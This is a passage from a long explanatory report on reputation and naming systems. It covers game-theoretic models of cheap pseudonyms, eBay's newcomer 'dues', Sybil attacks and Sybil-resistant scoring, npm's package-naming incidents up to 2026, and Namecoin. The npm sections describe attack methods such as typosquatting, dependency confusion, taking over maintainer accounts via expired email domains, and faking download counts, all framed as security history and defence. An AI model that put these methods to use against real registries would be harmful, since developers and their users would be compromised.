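A player who defects gains one point now but, if still in the game next period, gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of two points. The probability of still being in the game is 1 − α, so defecting brings no expected gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, meaning that no more than half the players leave each period. Even if each player accidentally makes the wrong move with a small probability ε, the average payoff under this rule stays above 1 − 2ε for any α below 0.3.

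The rule fails when identifiers are free, because an offender can take a new identifier and everyone cooperates with newcomers. The offender can therefore defect every period, gaining a point each time, without being punished.

Players could instead punish everybody for one person's offence, by defecting forever once anyone has defected. This sustains full cooperation if nobody makes a mistake, because taking a new name doesn't let anyone escape the punishment. But a single mistake ends cooperation for good, and the average payoff falls to 0. Limiting the punishment to a few periods helps only if mistakes are very rare. With 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one period in 23,000 is free of mistakes. Friedman and Resnick add that a system one person could bring down would attract somebody who wanted to bring it down for fun.

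### Paying dues

The alternative is to make a new identifier less attractive than an old one with a clean record. Veterans cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers, but when a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Anyone who breaks the rules does best to start again as a newcomer and go through the same treatment a second time.

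The dues need to be just large enough to cancel the one-point gain from cheating. Suppose veterans defect against newcomers with probability q. A cheat who returns under a new name meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and then loses two points whenever the veteran defects. With probability α the cheat meets another newcomer, and loses the one point that a veteran could have taken from that newcomer. The cheat must also still be in the game, which again has probability 1 − α. In a large population where mistakes are negligible, the gain and the expected loss balance when

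$$1 = (1-\alpha)\,q\,\big[2(1-\alpha) + \alpha\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

Every defection of this kind costs the pair one point in total, since the veteran gains one and the newcomer loses two. The share of players who defect in a period is α(1 − α)q, so the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is small when people stay a long time and large when they come and go:

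| Share leaving each period | Average stay | Chance that a veteran defects against a newcomer | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 periods | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10 periods | 58% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4 periods | 76% | 14.3% |

Over a lifetime, each player loses a little more than half a point, about half the payoff from one period of mutual cooperation.

Most of the people who pay dues have done nothing wrong, but Friedman and Resnick's main theorem is that no other arrangement loses noticeably less. For any α below 0.3, if mistakes are rare but the population is large enough that some occur in every period, no equilibrium has an average payoff meaningfully above 1 − α/(2 − α).

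The proof has two main steps. The first is that veterans must expect to do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the one-point gain from cheating, or somebody will cheat and come back under a new identity. Charging dues only after a period in which somebody defected, to spare most honest newcomers, does not work in a large population. Some defection always triggers the dues, and one more has almost no effect on how the group treats the next period's newcomers. The second step is that the least wasteful way to make veterans better off is to let them take from newcomers directly, because the veteran keeps part of what the newcomer loses. A probation period in which newcomers can do only small deals is less efficient, since nobody collects what they forgo.

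The result depends on the population being large relative to the error rate. In a small group that goes many periods without a mistake, imposing dues only after an offence could work. The model also assumes a complete and honest record of everyone's behaviour. Friedman and Resnick set aside the reliability of ratings, but they note that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because users feared getting one in return. Where ratings are missing or false, cooperation is likely to be lower than the theorem allows.

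### Dues on eBay

eBay let members rate each other after a sale, and it carried a member's ratings over when the member changed names. This did little to stop anyone who wanted a clean start, since a new email address was enough to open a new account. Friedman and Resnick describe newcomers paying dues there in practice. New sellers might have to accept lower prices, and a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear while shipping to established buyers at once. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send the card first.

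Early studies found that negative comments about sellers lowered selling prices for some kinds of goods, while positive comments had no clear effect. Those studies compared different sellers, who may have differed in more than their ratings. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem with an experiment in which an established seller of vintage postcards sold matched batches under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used the established name. This is a direct estimate of the dues a new seller pays, although it comes from one seller and one inexpensive product.

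The same team also compared new sellers with and without one or two negative ratings and found no effect on what buyers would pay. This fits the theory quite well. Buyers already discount an unknown name, so a new name with one or two negative ratings is worth about as much as one with none.

Sellers with established names have more to lose. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after a seller's first negative rating. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and they collected more negative ratings than usual just before they did. Some may have cheated their last customers before leaving. The account histories cannot show whether a seller who left had already opened another account.

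### Entry fees

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. One is to charge for each identifier. If a new name costs more than a cheat gains by dropping the old one, players can trust newcomers from the start. Slow or tedious registration would also deter cheats, but it would waste everyone's time, whereas a payment only moves money between parties.

The operator could share the fees equally among the players, so that each would get back about what they paid. This would encourage people to stay just to collect their share and would be unfair to those who expect to leave soon. The operator could keep the money instead, but players value money differently.

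Friedman and Resnick give an example in which 10% of players leave each period and a given sum matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. The game is worth ten points to a player over an average lifetime. A fee worth 1.1 points to a poor player is enough to stop that player from cheating, but the fee would have to be a hundred times higher to stop a rich one, and no poor player would pay that much to enter. A fee worth ten points to a poor player, the most that player might pay, would be worth only a tenth of a point to a rich player, who gains one point by cheating. A single fee can therefore exclude honest people and still fail to stop the wealthiest cheats.

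A 20-cent charge stopped most domain tasting, but fees are less useful against thieves whose gains range from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands.

Another option is a bond that players forfeit if they misbehave. It costs honest players less than a fee because they get it back, but someone must have the authority to decide who has misbehaved.

### One identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a free identifier that each person can obtain only once per "arena", such as a group of auctions or a set of support forums. An intermediary issues the identifiers but need not reveal, or even know, who holds which one. Ordinary disposable names remain available, but players defect against anyone who uses one, so choosing the once-only identifier is a credible promise not to return under another name. Players can go back to punishing only offenders, and newcomers no longer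 have to accept defection from established players. In the model this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes, even when players differ in wealth.

The intermediary can avoid learning who holds which identifier by using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope and carbon paper. Alice types her new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks her signature, confirms that she has not asked before, and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. Alice takes the letter out and can show that the intermediary approved the identifier without seeing it. In the electronic version, the identifier is a public key, and multiplying it by a random number hides it from the intermediary, as the envelope does. An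 intermediary could still guess who holds an identifier by watching which new one appears just after a request, so Alice should wait before using hers.

The scheme has costs of its own:

- Somebody must verify that each applicant is a distinct real person, which requires an identity system behind the anonymous one.
- The intermediary has to be a monopoly, because competing issuers would each give the same person an identifier unless they shared their records. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the role and auditing the winner.
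- A person can still get several identifiers by using the real identities of friends or strangers.
- Someone must decide how wide an arena should be. A wide arena makes a bad record follow its owner further, but it also links activities that people have good reason to keep apart. A seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name.

eBay came close to such a scheme when it offered optional identity checks through the credit bureau Equifax. As Friedman and Resnick (1999) noted in an earlier version of their paper, Equifax did not advertise a limit of one eBay name per person, so a seller with bad ratings could still register again. Ford and Strauss later proposed issuing the identifiers at "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each leaves with one online persona. They blame the disposability of online identities, and not anonymity itself, for most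 failures of accountability.

### Many identities at once

A cheat can also run many Sybil identities at once and have them vouch for each other. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) lists this, whitewashing, and careless or dishonest feedback as the three main threats to reputation systems.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to stop one party from posing as many without a central authority. Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, was concerned with file-sharing and storage networks that keep copies of data on several machines in case one is hostile. If one hostile machine can pose as all of them, the copies give no protection. A cryptographic key makes an identity lasting and hard to forge, but two keys may still belong to the same party, since anyone can generate another key.

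Without an authority, the only direct test is to demand something that a single party couldn't do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved that such tests have strict limits:

- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If the tests happen at different times, one machine can take them one after another and acquire any number of identities.
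- If participants accept anyone whom q existing members vouch for, a group of q attackers can admit as many fake members as it likes.
- If the members test applicants at different times, even the weakest attacker can satisfy separate groups of them in turn. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of 50 vouchers, that yields 20 identities.

Participants could prevent the attack only if they all had nearly equal resources, tested every identity at the same moment, and required more vouchers than there were attackers. Douceur concluded that no large network could meet these conditions.

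Fake identities still cost money. If the network does test everyone at once, the attacker has to pay for the computing power behind each identity, and a fake that costs more than it earns is not worth creating. But a test that the weakest honest participant can afford is also cheap for a rich attacker, and entry fees have the same problem.

Douceur also noticed that some networks depended on an authority without acknowledging it. One storage system identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, which oversees how addresses are handed out. If the rules for addresses changed, the system would lose its protection even if its code stayed the same. Agent names that depend on domains also rely on ICANN. The domain system guarantees that each name has one holder at a time, but it does not limit how many names a holder can have.

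### Scores that resist fake accounts

In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that if a registry cannot keep fake accounts out, a large class of scoring methods, called symmetric, cannot stop those accounts from affecting reputations. By the usual definition, which Traupman gives, a reputation system is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of ratings matters. An average of star ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages.

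Suppose an attacker copies a network of 1,000 accounts by creating 1,000 fake accounts that rate each other exactly as the real ones do. A symmetric method must then give each fake account the same score as the real account it copies, including the most trusted one. Loiseau's slides include a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric method can fully protect its rankings even from an attacker who adds only one account.

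An asymmetric method avoids this problem by starting from someone the person asking already trusts. The best-known one treats trust as water flowing through pipes. Each rating is a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and an account's score is the most water that can reach it from the person asking. An attacker can add any number of pipes between fake accounts, but all their water has to come through the ratings that real users gave the attacker, so no fake account can score higher than the attacker could alone.

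The attacker may still be able to overtake a rival. Say the person asking trusts Ann at 5 and Bob at 3, and Ann trusts Bob at 4. Bob scores 7, because trust also reaches him through Ann, and Ann scores 5. If Ann moves her rating of Bob to a fake account that nobody trusts, Bob's score drops to 3 and Ann comes out ahead. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) state in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that this "max-flow" method protects rankings as well as scores, but the example supports Loiseau, who denies it. Loiseau's slides list another method, PathRank, as protecting both. It ranks accounts by the shortest chain of trust leading to them, so a hundred independent recommendations may count for no more than one.

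Stannat and colleagues also point out that max-flow limits the score of each fake account but not their combined score. An attacker with a score of 5 can pass a score of 5 to each of 1,000 fake accounts. If other users do favours for anyone with a score of 5, the attacker can collect favours through all 1,000 accounts.

*Anduin* (2026), a proposal for marketplaces where agents hire each other, applies max-flow to payments. A buyer finds other buyers who have paid the same providers, then looks at whom else they have paid. An unknown provider cannot score more than the buyer has already paid known providers. To gain any score, a fake buyer must therefore spend real money with a provider the real buyer knows. If the buyer has spent $200 with known providers, no provider can score above 200, and those that reach the cap tie. A buyer with no history gets no help, because the cap is zero.

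Other defences look for the border between real and fake accounts. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), methods such as SybilGuard assume that honest users form a well-connected network with few links to fake accounts, and spread trust outward from known honest accounts. These methods fail against attacks at the edge of the network, where honest users have few connections. New users are often at the edge, so these defences also work least well for them.

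### Names for sale

A cheat can buy a good record instead of building one. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name, in a market where customers cannot see that a firm has changed hands. In this model, names with good records always find buyers, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy them. One reason is that an incompetent newcomer can get a good record only by buying it, whereas a competent one can also earn it. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

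Trade in names can also help customers. An owner about to retire has little reason to keep up standards, because no later business depends on them. An owner who can sell the name has a reason to stay honest, because a last-minute fraud would lower its price. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, studied this effect, and Friedman and Resnick cite it as an answer to the problem of players who cheat just before they leave. In Filipovich's (2000) models, however, trade in names never improved the quality of what customers received and sometimes made it worse. These results are theoretical, and whether customers benefit depends on the assumptions.

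In these models, a name keeps its residual trust when it is sold, as a domain does when it expires. A registry could publish each change of owner or reset the ratings after one. Either step would make a bought record less useful to a cheat, but only if the registry knew about the sale. An owner can sell an account by handing over its password or private key, which leaves no trace in the registry.

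### When cheating pays: an illustration

Cheating pays when the one-time gain exceeds the cost of a new identity plus the income lost while rebuilding trust. If G is the gain, c the cost of the identity and L the lost income, the condition is

$$G > c + L$$

The following figures are invented for illustration. A seller with a good record earns $500 a month. Under a new name, the seller would earn $200 in the first month, $300 in the second, $400 in the third and $500 from then on. Starting over therefore costs $300 + $200 + $100 = $600 in lost earnings. If a new identity costs $15, about the price of a domain name, cheating is profitable only when the gain is more than $615. A seller who kept a $400 prepayment without doing the work would end up $215 worse off, while one who kept $1,000 would end up $385 better off.

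| Situation | Cost of identity | Income lost | Cheating pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are wary of newcomers, identity costs $15 | $15 | $600 | $615 |
| The same, but identity is free | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Identity is free and customers trust newcomers fully | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Entry fee of $600, customers trust newcomers fully | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Seller buys an account with a good record for $100 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
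| Seller already runs a second account with a good record | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Making identities free lowers the threshold by only $15, because nearly all of the deterrent was the income lost to customers' wariness. If customers also stop being wary, even the smallest fraud is profitable. A $600 fee would deter fraud as well as the dues do, but an honest seller who stays for only one month and earns $500 would lose money by joining.

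The condition also assumes that every fraud ruins the seller's record. If customers notice or report only half of the frauds, the expected cost of cheating falls by half, and the threshold in the first row drops from $615 to about $308. Cheap fake ratings lower the threshold further. On some agent registries in 2026, a seller can fake a good record for a fraction of a cent, and so loses almost no income by starting again.

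## Package names on npm, 2014 to 2026

Installing the wrong npm package can harm a developer immediately, because the package's code can run during installation, whereas someone who opens the wrong website usually has to do something more, such as type a password, before losing anything.

When a developer types `npm install cross-env`, the npm program looks up the versions listed under that name in the registry, picks one, downloads its files and unpacks them. It then does the same for every package that cross-env depends on, and for their dependencies. Until July 2026 it also ran any setup scripts in these packages without prompting the developer. Package authors use these scripts for ordinary jobs such as compiling a component for the developer's machine, but a script can read whatever the developer can read, often including passwords and cloud access keys.

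If the author of a popular package mistypes a dependency's name, everyone who installs that package gets the wrong code. Most projects also accept newer versions of their dependencies within some range, so whoever controls a name can send new code to existing users without those users typing the name again. A website's owner can change its pages too, but a browser limits what a page can do to the visitor's computer, and npm sets no such limit on a package.

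### kik and left-pad, 2016

In 2016 Kik, whose messaging app had over 200 million users, wanted the npm package name kik, which the programmer Azer Koçulu was already using. When the two could not agree, Kik asked for help from npm, Inc., which then ran the registry, and npm sided with Kik. npm's dispute policy aims to give users the package they expect, and it thought many people typing `npm install kik` would expect something connected with the app. npm called this an editorial choice unrelated to trademark law. Unlike a UDRP panel, it could take the name without finding that Koçulu had acted in bad faith.

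The policy was less disruptive to existing users than a domain transfer is, because the company would have had to publish its package under a new major version number, and Koçulu's versions would have stayed in the registry for projects that used them.

Koçulu unpublished kik and 272 other packages. One was left-pad, a few lines of code that pad a piece of text. Many thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and on the afternoon of 22 March npm saw hundreds of failed installs a minute. Another developer, Cameron Westland, published a working copy as version 1.0.0 within ten minutes. Some widely used tools required exactly version 0.0.3, so installs kept failing until npm restored that version from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

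Westland could help because npm let anyone take over an abandoned name if they used new version numbers. Volunteers took the other names about as quickly, in some cases publishing empty packages to keep out malware. An attacker could have taken the names instead and reached every project that depended on them and accepted newer versions.

npm promised to make it harder to unpublish a version that other packages needed. It also promised to put a placeholder under the name of any fully unpublished package with known dependents, so that a stranger would have to ask npm's support staff for the name. From 2016, users could no longer delete a package more than 24 hours after publishing it.

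### crossenv and the naming rule, 2017

On 19 July 2017 a user called hacktask published about 40 packages with names close to popular ones. One was crossenv, which copied cross-env without the hyphen. It sent the developer's environment variables, where many developers keep their keys, to a server at hacktask.net. Nobody reported it to npm for 13 days.

Few people installed the fake packages. crossenv had 679 downloads, but automatic mirrors, which copy everything in the registry, download a typical package 30 to 40 times. hacktask had published 16 versions of it, so mirrors could account for up to 640 of the downloads. npm estimated at most 50 real installations. Most of the other packages had fewer than 100 downloads. But hacktask paid nothing for the names, and a single company's cloud keys could have been worth a great deal.

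npm banned hacktask's email address and admitted that this would not keep the person out, since anyone can get another address. It then turned to the names themselves. Staff built a tool that flagged new names similar to existing ones and reviewed the results by hand. Many lookalikes differed only in punctuation, which led npm to adopt its rule against names that match an existing one apart from punctuation.

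That rule would have stopped crossenv and babelcli. It would not have stopped mongose, which drops one letter from mongoose and had the second-highest number of downloads, or jquery.js, which adds two letters to jquery. The rule also applies only to new packages, so JSONStream and jsonstream, two different packages from when npm allowed capital letters, both remained in the registry. An honest author whose name fails the test can publish under a scope instead, as npm recommends.

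### Removed names, January 2018

On 6 January 2018 npm mistakenly deleted the account of a developer called floatdrop, along with 102 packages. A spammer had copied the description of one of floatdrop's packages, and npm's spam filter linked the two accounts. An employee acted on the warning with a tool that removes a user and all their packages at once. Staff realised the error within a minute but needed hours to undo it. In the meantime, other users published new packages under 11 of the deleted names, including require-from-string, on which many projects depended.

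None of the replacements was harmful. According to npm's *Incident report* (2018), ten were exact copies of the missing code and the eleventh contained text from the Bible. npm already put placeholders under names it deleted at a user's request, but not under names it deleted as spam. It responded by allowing only its own staff and the original publisher to reuse a name in the first 24 hours after its deletion.

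A day is long enough to reverse a mistake but too short to protect a project that still depends on the name a month later, so the placeholder matters more. Someone who wanted a popular name could also have copied its owner's descriptions into spam and waited for npm to remove the owner, an attack that npm did not discuss.

### Dependency confusion, 2021

Companies also keep private packages on their own servers, under names that outsiders are not supposed to know. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described how he had used such names to run code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. He found the names in files the companies had accidentally exposed, then published packages with the same names and high version numbers on public registries. Many install tools checked both the private and public sources and took the highest version, so they fetched Birsan's packages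 even though nobody had mistyped a name.

A test for similar names cannot detect this attack, because the private name is not in the public registry. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* states that npm cannot detect it either and advises companies to put their private packages in scopes. Unlike the earlier episodes, this one led to advice rather than rules, and each company has to act on it.

### Scopes and who claims them

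npm introduced scopes in 2014. A company called Acme that owns the scope @acme is safe from dependency confusion there, even if outsiders learn that it uses a private package called @acme/billing. Public packages in a scope are free to publish, and each user's own name serves as a scope.

A scope such as @acme protects a company from dependency confusion only if the company has registered it on the public registry. The company can name its internal packages @acme/billing and @acme/login without registering the scope, but a stranger could then claim it and publish packages under both names.

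Users also tend to assume that a scope shows who made a package, so a squatter can benefit from claiming an unclaimed scope that sounds official. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) reports a package called @typescript_eslinter/eslint that imitated @typescript-eslint/eslint-plugin, changing both the scope and the package name. It also reports a case on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where account names work much like scopes. An account called TheBlock imitated TheBloke, one of whose models had 92,000 downloads a month. Plugins on ClawHub later borrowed that registry's official scopes in the same way.

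### Detecting confusing names

Researchers first looked for lookalike names by measuring Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. Taylor and colleagues used it to compare the names of the many little-used packages with those of the few popular ones, because an attacker has no reason to imitate a package nobody uses.

Neupane and colleagues (2023) showed how much this misses. They described 13 kinds of name confusion and built a detector, Typomind, that also compares the meanings of words in names. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The table gives examples from their classification and types that Jiang and colleagues added.

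| Kind of confusion | Genuine name | Confusing name |
|---|---|---|
| One character missing | crypto | crypt |
| Words in another order | python-nmap | nmap-python |
| Same meaning | bz2file | bzip |
| Other spelling | colorama | colourama |
| Scope turned into a prefix | @cicada/render | cicada-render |
| Similar publisher | meta-llama | facebook-llama |
| Command typed as a name | `npm i --help` | `npm i help` |

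Some squatted names match command-line options. People who want the help page but leave out the dashes in `npm install --help` install a package called `help` instead. Other squatted names are ones that language models hallucinate.

Typomind recognised 1,000 of 1,239 confirmed attacks. Neupane and colleagues also reported 640,482 packages with suspicious names and no detected malware, over 500 for every attack in their collection. Jiang and colleagues took a random sample of these packages and could still examine 601. They judged 464 (77%) to be harmless and the other 137 to be stealthy threats, meaning lookalikes that might turn malicious later. In 32 of 240 confirmed attacks on npm, the attacker waited at least five days after the first release before adding malware. The error rate of any detector is therefore hard to measure, because a lookalike that is clean when checked may not be a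 false alarm.

ConfuGuard works in two stages. It first compares each name with those of popular packages, which on npm means at least 5,000 downloads a week, and flags names within two character changes or very close in meaning. It then checks for signs of a false alarm, such as a different purpose from the popular package, a shared maintainer or a history of regular updates, using a language model for some of these checks. The second stage raises the time per package from 0.12 seconds to 6.8 seconds.

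Jiang and colleagues report that ConfuGuard cut false alarms from 77% to 13%, but the two rates are based on different sets of packages. The 77% covers only packages in which scanners had found no malware, while the 13% also includes hundreds of confirmed attacks, which lowers the share of false alarms. Among the sampled packages, ConfuGuard flagged 152, of which 72 (47%) were harmless. That is still a clear improvement, since ConfuGuard dismissed 391 harmless packages that Typomind had flagged.

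Results were worse in use. Over three months at a security company, analysts examined 1,561 flagged packages and confirmed 301 as threats, of which only 63 contained malware. They labelled the other 1,260 (81%) as false alarms, although some were probably stealthy threats that nobody had time to confirm. When the team tested the system on the harmless packages from this set that still had records, it flagged 52%.

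One false alarm flagged a package owned by a customer of the security company, and the customer complained that the warning had damaged its reputation. The company responded by creating a list of trusted publishers whose packages the system ignores. A registry that blocks names automatically takes a bigger risk, as the removal of floatdrop's packages showed.

*AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce false alarms by also comparing the two packages' size, file lists, dependencies and code, on the theory that an impostor is usually a small program that steals data and looks nothing like the library it imitates. On the two collections that ConfuGuard used, the paper reports false-alarm rates 11% to 35% lower than those of ConfuGuard and Typomind. The method should work less well against an attacker who copies the real library and adds a few lines. Jiang and colleagues found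 one such case in a Java registry, where a package seemed identical to the genuine one but sent users' login details to the attacker.

### Borrowed reputations

An attacker can avoid all these tests by taking over a package that people already use. In 2018 Dominic Tarr, who no longer used his popular package event-stream, gave it for free to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The volunteer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which later contained code to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The code did nothing in other projects, so their developers were unlikely to notice it. Li and colleagues cite the case as the standard example of how one popular dependency can expose thousands of projects. The new maintainer acquired the package's name, download figures and years of honest releases, much as a buyer acquires a firm's good name in Tadelis's models.

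A lapsed domain can have the same effect without the owner's consent. npm publishes the email address that each author used when releasing a package. An attacker can search these addresses for expired domains, buy one and ask npm for a password reset. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a forum user who paid $8 for the domain in the email address of a package's only author. By that user's estimate, a password reset would then have let them send code to roughly 70,000 companies.

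npm periodically looks for accounts whose email domains have expired or no longer accept mail, and blocks password resets for them. Because a lapsed domain does not come back on sale at once, a check every few weeks should catch most cases. It cannot catch a domain that the previous owner sold before it expired.

Attackers can also fake popularity. He et al. (2024) counted 4.5 million suspected fake stars on GitHub, where programmers star projects they like or want to follow. Download counts are even easier to inflate, and crossenv's was inflated by accident. At the 40 automatic downloads per version that npm saw in 2017, a package with no users could reach 5,000 downloads in a week by publishing 125 versions. ConfuGuard would then treat it as a popular package worth protecting, unless an analyst had already flagged it. ConfuGuard also counts having more than five published versions as a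 sign of legitimacy, and crossenv had 16. Signs that take time to earn, such as a package's age, are harder to fake, but an attacker who takes over an old package gets those too.

### Stolen accounts, 2025 and 2026

Naming rules don't stop an attacker who publishes under the genuine name. In September 2025 the npm maintainer Josh Junon received an email that appeared to come from npm's support staff. According to Codekeeper, it told him to update his two-factor authentication on a lookalike website. The attackers then released malicious versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug, which together had over 2.5 billion downloads a week. The new code intercepted cryptocurrency payments and replaced the recipient's address with the attackers'.

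npm removed the versions within two hours of the first report. The security company Wiz estimated that the code had reached 10% of cloud environments by then, though the attackers seem to have stolen very little. By comparison, crossenv and its punctuation trick had reached at most 50 machines in 13 days. Squatting still played a part, since a lookalike web address gave the attackers their way in.

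A week later, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of their packages. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 compromised packages and over 500 malicious versions.

Attacks of this type continued through 2026:

- In March, attackers hijacked a maintainer's account at axios, a library with over 100 million weekly downloads, and added a malicious dependency, according to Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*.
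- In June, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, reported backdoors in 32 packages inside the official scope of the software company Red Hat. Developers who had carefully checked the scope received the malware anyway.
- In August, the ChainDrop worm infected over 400 packages with two billion monthly installs, by the count of Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher number, from the security company Aikido.

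*Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Amazon has tied four npm attacks to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group. The fees and dues in Friedman and Resnick's model would do little to deter a state-backed attacker.

npm's main answer to stolen credentials is trusted publishing, which has been generally available since July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, the online folder that holds a project's code, may publish a package. GitHub then proves to npm that a release comes from there, and npm issues a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent password to steal. Each release also gets a provenance record, a signed statement of which repository built it.

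That record establishes control but doesn't show how the control is used. In August 2026 attackers released ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). An attacker who gets into the repository or the automated build process receives a genuine certificate for the malware.

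Trusted publishing also had a naming flaw, which Bloom Security reported to GitHub in June 2026. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and included it in its message to npm, but npm checked only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often claim the old name, add a file with the right filename and publish new versions of the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom found over 1,500 exposed packages, with more than a million monthly downloads in total, and tested the attack on a package of its own. Nobody knows whether an attacker exploited the flaw.

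npm was therefore relying on an identifier that someone else could take over once its holder gave it up, although the message also contained one that nobody could take over. npm now ties a configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release, and unused configurations expire after 48 hours. GitHub has not said whether it also fixed configurations already in use before the change.

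### What npm checks now

By December 2026, npm had added a check for most of the attacks in its history. Each leaves a gap.

| Attack | What npm does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Refuses names that differ only in punctuation, and blocks other suspected typosquats | Added words, similar meanings, official-sounding scopes |
| Public copy of a private name | Recommends scopes | Any private name outside a scope that the company owns |
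| Reuse of a removed name | Uses placeholders and a 24-hour block | Names without a placeholder, after a day |
| Password reset through an expired domain | Blocks the reset when a check finds the domain expired | Domains that change hands without expiring |
| Stolen password | Requires 2FA for maintainers of the most used packages | Phishing sites that also collect the second proof |
| Stolen long-lived token | Revoked the old permanent tokens in December 2025 | Newer tokens that skip 2FA, until about January 2027 |
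| Malicious setup script | Does not run it unless the developer allows it | Code that runs when a program uses the package |

The last check arrived with version 12 of the npm program in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that a project now needs a list of packages whose scripts may run. This would have stopped crossenv's script and probably the axios attack, but not the altered chalk and debug, whose code waited for a cryptocurrency payment. Somebody must also judge each script, and AI agents now do much of the installing. Bloom, which sells security software, estimates that agents on a developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, not counting dependencies.

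GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a stronger protection that maintainers can add. A new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with 2FA, even if an automated process uploaded it. An attacker who has broken into the build process must then also deceive a maintainer. Staged publishing and trusted publishing are both optional, and InfoQ notes that adoption of both is uneven.

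GitHub also increasingly relies on delays. An account with popular packages now cannot publish for 72 hours after its owner changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, waits three days before suggesting a new version. Since October 2026, large customers have been able to block versions younger than an age they choose, using a package firewall that GitHub offers as a preview (GitHub, 2026).

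In the discussion that InfoQ reports, critics called delay a crude answer and asked npm to let authors sign packages with their own keys. A defender replied that a hijacked build process would sign the malware too. That is true if the build process holds the key, but a key kept on the author's own machine would have exposed the malicious releases made through trusted publishing.

A three-day wait would have protected users from the altered versions of chalk and debug, which npm removed within hours because so many people used them. It would not have helped most of crossenv's victims, since that package stayed in the registry for 13 days, or protected users from lookalikes whose authors added malware weeks after release. Delay works best for popular packages, because people notice their malicious versions quickly. A squatted name with only a handful of users can stay up for longer than developers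 would be willing to wait.

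## ENS and other blockchain names, 2011 to 2026

npm can remove a package, and a UDRP panel can transfer a domain. The designers of blockchain naming systems wanted nobody to have either power. They put names in a ledger that many independent computers keep, where only the holder of a name's cryptographic key can change what the name points to.

### Namecoin

Namecoin, the first of these systems, started in April 2011 as a modified copy of Bitcoin. People mainly used it for website addresses ending in .bit, which browsers can open only with extra software. To register a name, a buyer publishes a hash of it and reveals the name at least 12 blocks (about two hours) later, so nobody watching the network can register it first.

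Registering a Namecoin name originally destroyed 50 namecoins, but this fee halved about every two months until it rounded to zero. After that, a buyer only had to lock up 0.01 namecoin in the name and pay a small fee to the miners, who run the ledger. Holders must renew about every 250 days and pay only the miners' fee to do so. Nobody checks registrations against trademarks or hears complaints about them.

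*An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design* (Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues, 2015) tested how many .bit names led to a working website.

| Names that passed each test | Number left |
|---|---|
| Registered .bit names | 119,624 |
| Point to a server | 9,354 |
| The server answers | 5,374 |
| Do not belong to one of three large squatters | 745 |
| Do not duplicate another page | 455 |
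| Show something other than an error or default page | 278 |
| Have at least 15 words and images | 222 |
| Lead to a site with no ordinary domain name | 28 |

A better count of names in genuine use is 222, or about one in 540, rather than the commonly quoted 28. The last test removed 194 sites because their owners also had an ordinary address, but a second address is still a real use of a name. Both counts miss any site that answered only over an encrypted connection.

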